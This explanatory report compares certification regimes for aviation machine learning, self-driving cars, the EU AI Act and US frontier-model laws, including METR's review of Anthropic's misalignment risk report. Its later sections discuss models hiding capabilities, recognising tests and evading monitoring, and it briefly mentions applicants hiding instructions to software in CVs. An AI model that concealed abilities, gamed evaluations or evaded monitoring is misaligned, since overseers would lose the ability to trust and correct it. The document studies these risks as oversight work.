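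Makers would also like a technical standard that both European and American regulators accept, as they accept DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. EUROCAE once expected to publish it by the end of 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The document is still a draft, and the supporting volumes with explanations and use cases are due in mid-2027.

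According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

| Use of machine learning in an aircraft | Position in the published guidance and the draft standard |
|---|---|
| Frozen model trained on labelled examples, Level C or D | EASA accepts applications, and ED-324 covers these levels |
| The same model at Level A or B | EASA does not yet accept it, and ED-324 gives no guidance |
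| Model trained without labels | EASA accepts it only at Level D |
| Model that keeps learning in flight | EASA's initial approvals require training beforehand, and the US regulator's require a frozen model |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products instead of a general framework. Its test case is a small neural network by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so the function is at Level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full.

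This example shows that a neural network can fit into existing certification procedures, but it is a very easy case because a poor altitude recommendation only makes the aircraft burn more fuel. It is weak evidence that the same method would work for a network that lands the aircraft.

The FAA also worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The agency wants makers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the domain, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The objection is a good one because a careful training process can still produce a bad network, and only measurements of that network will show it. Under DO-178C, by contrast, developers have definite requirements to check code against.

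### Four standards for cars

Car engineers use several standards that address different causes of danger. The table adapts the questions that Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, uses to summarise three of them. The last row describes a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020.

| Standard | What it adds | Example for the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Is the specified function implemented correctly? | A short circuit blocks the braking command |
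| ISO 21448 | Is the specified function safe enough even when nothing is broken? | Low sun blinds a camera that works as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Can people trust the decisions of the AI components? | The network misses wheelchair users because few appeared in training |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case for an autonomous vehicle cover everything it should? | The argument never mentions roadworks |

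ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives principles for building an argument about each particular AI system, rather than a list of objectives like that of DO-178C. It explains that nobody can yet write detailed requirements for a process or product that would make an AI system's remaining risk acceptably low.

### A safety case for the braking system

Such an argument is called a safety case. A real one can run to hundreds of pages, but its structure is simple. This example uses invented figures.

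| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | By day, in towns and at up to 50 km/h, the car hits at most 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians who step out at least 35 metres ahead |
| Argument | The car hits someone only if the network misses the person or the car fails to stop. If each happens in at most 1 in 2,000 encounters, the total is at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence that the network sees the person | It recognised the pedestrian in time in all 6,000 recorded encounters, so by the rule of three it misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 |
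| Evidence that the car stops | Even on a wet road it needs only about 30 metres, track tests agree, and service records put brake failures below 1 in 2,000 |

An assessor might challenge this case by asking where the 6,000 recordings came from. Suppose test cars saved a recording only when their own network detected a pedestrian. The network could then be missing one person in ten, and none of those people would appear in the data. The argument would fail even though the recordings are genuine and the arithmetic is correct, because it depends on the unstated assumption that the recorded encounters are typical of all encounters.

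The maker can repair the link by recording continuously and having people search the footage for pedestrians. Suppose they find 6,000 new encounters, and the network missed the pedestrian in two. The upper limit on the miss rate is now about 1 in 950, and adding the brake failures raises it to about 1 in 640, so the original claim fails. The maker must then improve the network or make a weaker claim, which the regulator can accept or reject.

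### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence against it. Leveson thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

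The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

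Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for risks instead of reassurance. Newer methods such as Assurance 2.0 also require authors to search for "defeaters" (specific reasons why a step might be wrong, such as the question about the recordings) and to record how they answered each one.

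Defenders add that a checklist doesn't remove the bias. An engineer can tick off objectives as uncritically as they can write an argument, and a critic can at least see which assumptions to attack in a written argument. This reply is convincing when a capable critic has access to the data and gains nothing from approval. Leveson's criticism still mostly holds if the maker chooses and pays the assessor. Writing down defeaters helps only if somebody thinks of the right ones, and the people who write a safety case are unlikely to notice an assumption they all share.

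### The UN regulations on automated driving

The international rules for automated driving rely on more than a safety case. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, writes rules for approving types of vehicle, and countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The speed limit for this automated driving was 60 km/h at first and has been 130 km/h since 2023.

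Regulation 157 combines four kinds of evidence. The authority audits the maker's procedures for finding and dealing with safety risks. It assesses the maker's written argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It has the car tested on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must monitor cars in use and report critical incidents.

A broader draft regulation would extend this mix to automated driving in general, including driverless vehicles. The forum planned to vote on it in June 2026. A UN regulation takes about six months to enter into force after members receive formal notice, so even if the vote happened as planned, no manufacturer could have an approval under it by early December 2026.

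Roadworks show why the regulators want several kinds of evidence. An examiner can set out cones on a test track and see whether the car stops, but has time to try only a few layouts. The safety case can cover many more if the maker's data include them. The audit checks whether the company would learn of a new kind of closure and update its cars, but it gives no direct evidence of how any car behaves. Reports from use show how the cars behave at actual roadworks, but only after they are on the road.

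### Process, product, argument or organisation

| Scheme | What the assessment is mainly about | What would show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on automatic braking | The product | The car touches the target in a track test |
| DO-178C | The process behind one program | A requirement without a test, or code without a requirement |
| Learning assurance | The process, the data and the measured performance of one model | A gap in the data, or more errors than the bound allows |
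| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | The argument | A broken link between evidence and claim |
| UN Regulation 157 | The organisation, the argument and the product | A failed audit, a broken link, a failed test or a pattern of incidents |

These differences matter most after an accident. A single collision doesn't disprove a process certificate or a safety case that allowed for some collisions, so the regulator has to decide whether the accident is within the risk it accepted or is evidence that the approval was flawed.

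Aviation can rely on process when certifying software because engineers have decades of experience with software developed that way. Neural networks have no comparable record, so certifying one by its process requires more supporting measurements. The motor industry also lacks that record, but it can collect evidence from use much faster, since a fleet of taxis has more encounters with pedestrians in a day than engineers could stage on a test track in a year.

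### Losing permission to use the freeway

California used evidence of this kind against Waymo on 11 November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which requires companies to hold a permit before they run driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from freeways (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

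The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

Waymo's good crash record is compatible with the ban because it comes from city streets and gives little information about closed freeway lanes. The DMV could also conclude, without crash statistics, that Waymo's earlier correction had been inadequate. The agency had imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but cars then entered another closure.

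The DMV reduced the operating domain by excluding California freeways, but Waymo's taxis can still run on city streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

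California went further in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path.

The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists, so it can still collect new evidence. How much it needs depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 2,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need 6,000 closures without a mistake. Few test cars meet that many, so the company will probably have to use simulated closures as well, and the DMV will have to judge whether the simulations are realistic.

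A recall is another way to act on evidence from use. Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the owners, then remedy it for free, which for a driverless car often means a software update. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November and that one of the defects had no fix yet. Until it has a fix, the company can reduce the risk mainly by limiting where and when its cars drive.

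## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act and audits of frontier models

The EU's AI Act applies a single set of duties to uses as different as exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, whereas aircraft and car regulators each deal with one kind of machine. Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the Act's conformity assessment procedure.

### From classification to the CE mark

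The maker, called the provider in the Act, first works out which rules apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, including CV-sorting software for recruitment. For some other systems, the only duty is to disclose that they are AI, and most systems carry no new duties.

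A system in a high-risk field can be exempt from these duties if it performs only a minor task, such as putting applications into a common format. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's criticism that industry lobbying made such exemptions broad. The exemptions never cover software that profiles people, so a program that ranks applicants on their personal history is high-risk. The refund agent is not high-risk, whatever its error rate, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include customer refunds. It therefore needs no conformity assessment, but customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI.

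The provider of the ranking software then has to fulfil the duties in Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | Duty | What the provider might produce |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | A list of ways the software could harm applicants, with a countermeasure for each |
| 10 | Use suitable data and examine it for bias | A record of where the past applications came from and which groups are rare in them |
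| 11 | Keep technical documentation | A file on the design, training and tests |
| 12 | Record events automatically | A log of every ranking |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | A manual for employers, with the expected accuracy and known weaknesses |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | A way for recruiters to question and overrule a ranking |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test results, and protection against applicants who hide instructions to the software in their CVs |

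Most of these duties concern what the provider does and writes down. Article 15 concerns how well the software works but sets no minimum figure, and trained readers disagree about what it means by "appropriate". In *MARLA* (2026), Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, one of whom works at the European AI Office, expect much of conformity assessment to rest on expert judgement because there are no agreed thresholds for accuracy, bias or robustness. They write that an engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art, and that neither can easily tell whether the other's work is adequate.

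The provider must state the software's accuracy in the instructions. Suppose it writes that the software places 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified in the top half of the ranking. An authority can test that figure and may find that the true share is 70%. Although the provider chose both the measure and the number, others can refute its claim.

For nearly all the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to run the software or read its documentation. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that the development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation.

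Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority. The body examines the quality system and the documentation, can see the training data, and can run its own tests. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model. Its certificates for biometric systems last at most four years. AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product, which often also involves a notified body.

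The provider of the ranking software then takes legal responsibility for compliance by signing an EU declaration of conformity, which it keeps for ten years. It registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The provider must keep collecting data on how the software performs after sale. It generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if somebody has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates against older applicants could count. National authorities can demand the documentation and the data, test the system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large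 company.

### Standards that do not exist yet

Harmonised standards are meant to specify what duties such as "appropriate" accuracy require of providers. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers until someone shows otherwise (the "presumption of conformity").

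Suppose a standard required providers to measure ranking errors separately for men and women, and set a maximum difference. A provider that met the limit would be presumed to comply and would not have to defend its choice of measure. An authority could still prove a breach, for example by showing that the software ranked parents unfairly after career breaks, but it would have to provide the evidence.

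The harmonised standards for high-risk systems are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development. A standard supports a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, this one would help a provider show that it manages quality properly, but not that its system's rankings are accurate.

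The standards also affect who checks biometric systems. A provider may choose internal control instead of a notified body only if the relevant standards exist and it has followed them in full. Publishing these standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny.

The delay is one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved several dates.

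| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national "sandbox" in each country, where companies can try out systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus also added a ninth prohibition, on AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, which took effect in December 2026. A company that sells ranking software today does not have to complete a conformity assessment for another year.

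Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that these changes are more cosmetic than real. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU has only gained time. Until the standards exist, it is hard to judge whether the demands are excessive, because the cost of complying with a duty like Article 15 depends on the tests a provider has to run. The extra time is useful if the standards arrive well before December 2027. If they don't, providers will have to choose their own requirements, as they would have in 2026.

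### What the mark on the box establishes

A valid CE mark on the ranking software means the provider has declared that it followed the procedure and that the software meets the Act's requirements. In most cases nobody else has checked. Because the declaration covers the software as well as the procedure, it is false if the software breaches Article 15. But the evidence behind it is mainly documentation, which can be complete and accurate even if the software treats people badly.

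Suppose the provider tests for differences by sex, age and nationality, finds none, and records the results correctly. The software also ranks applicants lower if they studied part-time, as many disabled applicants did, but nobody thought to test for this. An assessor who compares the file with the Act finds a risk list, a data record and a set of tests, all in order. To discover the problem, someone has to question whether the risk list is complete or run the software on pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant studied part-time or full-time.

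### Models without an operating domain

Unlike the provider of the ranking software, the developer of a large language model cannot say who will use its product and for what. The same model may rank applicants for one customer, write malware for another and give medical advice to a third, so a certificate has no single operating domain to cover.

The AI Act therefore has separate duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The developer must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A company that builds ranking software on the model must still take that software through the high-risk procedure.

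Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing used in training, not what the model does. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act requires no conformity assessment or CE mark for these models. The Commission supervises their developers directly. It has been able to fine them since August 2026, and it can also restrict or recall a model.

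In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter examine each model for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. They define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The chapter also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. As with the ranking software's accuracy, the developer sets the limit it will be measured against, although the AI Office can object.

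According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission describes the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. A developer that signs the code has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission can disagree without rebutting a legal presumption.

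### American laws and bills

Three US states have passed laws for large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The laws differ mainly in who checks the developer's account of its own safety work. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), gives the dates and reporting deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the audits.

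| Law | In force | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about the risks, but the state does not decide how much risk the framework may allow.

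This gives developers a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. His defence is understandable, since a company that can be fined for missing an ambitious target may drop it. But the arrangement also means that complying with the framework shows less than a reader might assume.

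An audit can catch a developer that does not follow its published framework. If the auditor checks only whether the company ran the tests it promised, a company that promised easy tests will pass. Checking whether the tests could have revealed a serious danger can expose a weak framework, but it requires far more access and expertise.

Congress has passed no comparable federal law. Members had made three major proposals by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

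Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Under an approval rule like Schiff's, the regulator would have to decide what evidence is enough for a model whose uses nobody can list, a problem every other scheme shares.

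### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside assessment of a frontier model already exists. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models between February and July. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

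Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, arranged much like a safety case. Three of them carry most of the argument:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably cannot do much harm unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would probably, or at least possibly, prevent it.

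For the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might hide more ability than Anthropic believes, change suddenly as they grow, or recognise tests more often than it thinks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of this part of Anthropic's Risk Report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could read passages withheld from the public but lacked an employee's access to the company's systems and data. Anthropic could veto publication or remove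 any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

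The two halves of this verdict are consistent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence puts the chance of serious hidden misalignment between 1% and 30%, and that a misaligned model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then at most 0.03%, although nobody has ruled out misalignment. If a more capable successor would have a 1 in 5 chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the risk is between 0.2% and 6%. Whether the successor is acceptable now depends on better evidence about misalignment, which hardly mattered for the first model.

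An assurance based on a model's limited abilities quickly goes out of date. METR assessed models as they stood in July, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review appeared.

METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion earlier, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded largely by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

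### More access, less to show

Five days before METR's October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants to close the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems.

The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a question that readers could not have settled from the public report.

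The public still can't check METR's answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Deeper access makes the assessor better informed, but readers have to rely more on the assessor's judgement and honesty.

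*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, so METR's position differs from that of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

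The point about evaluators' lack of power is the stronger one. METR has published criticism that Anthropic presumably did not welcome, which is some evidence that METR is independent in practice, but it cannot make Anthropic delay a model or improve its monitoring. The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators inside the companies a legal basis, and the Illinois audits will at least be compulsory.

### Paperwork and accountability

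Critics say that such regimes certify paperwork. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Tao and colleagues warn that online compliance checkers may create a false sense of compliance. One of the tools they studied had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The critics are mostly right about the evidence, because internal control involves checking documentation and the state laws mainly require developers to keep their own promises.

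Defenders can reply that the law rarely requires proof that people will comply. It forbids employers to discriminate, lets victims sue and punishes offenders, without anyone certifying that an employer will never discriminate. Paperwork makes this enforcement easier. If the ranking software turns out to treat disabled applicants unfairly, investigators can use the logs to find out whom it affected and the risk file to check whether the provider had considered the problem. Regulators can also fine a provider just for lying in the file.

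Liability law is also becoming more useful. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement, the court presumes it was defective. The court can also presume this if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. In either case, a pedestrian injured because a car's braking network failed to detect them would not have to explain what went wrong in the network's million weights.

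Victims can only sue over harm they notice, and a rejected job applicant sees only their own result. Suppose hiring software shortlists 20% of applicants overall but 15% of disabled applicants. Any one disabled applicant would probably have been rejected anyway, and only someone who compares thousands of rankings can see the difference. The product liability directive doesn't cover this loss either, since it is limited to injury, damaged property and lost data. Applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, and probably on an authority or campaign group that can obtain the logs.

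Correction also requires learning from what goes wrong. Buscemi and colleagues point out that incident reports, market surveillance and sandboxes produce information under the AI Act, but no common framework connects them. They cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes that found little evidence that benefits to participating firms led to better regulation overall. If national authorities don't share their findings, the same faulty ranking method could pass through 27 national systems.

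Accountability is weakest against the harms in Anthropic's risk report, because no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe and an incident report within 72 hours would come too late. Evidence in advance matters most for these harms, although METR's review shows how thin it still is. According to Anthropic's report, a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from the company's own use. Internal use can begin long before a model goes on sale, and a regulator that can only refuse permission to release a model would have no say over that period. SB 53 does require developers to send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state.
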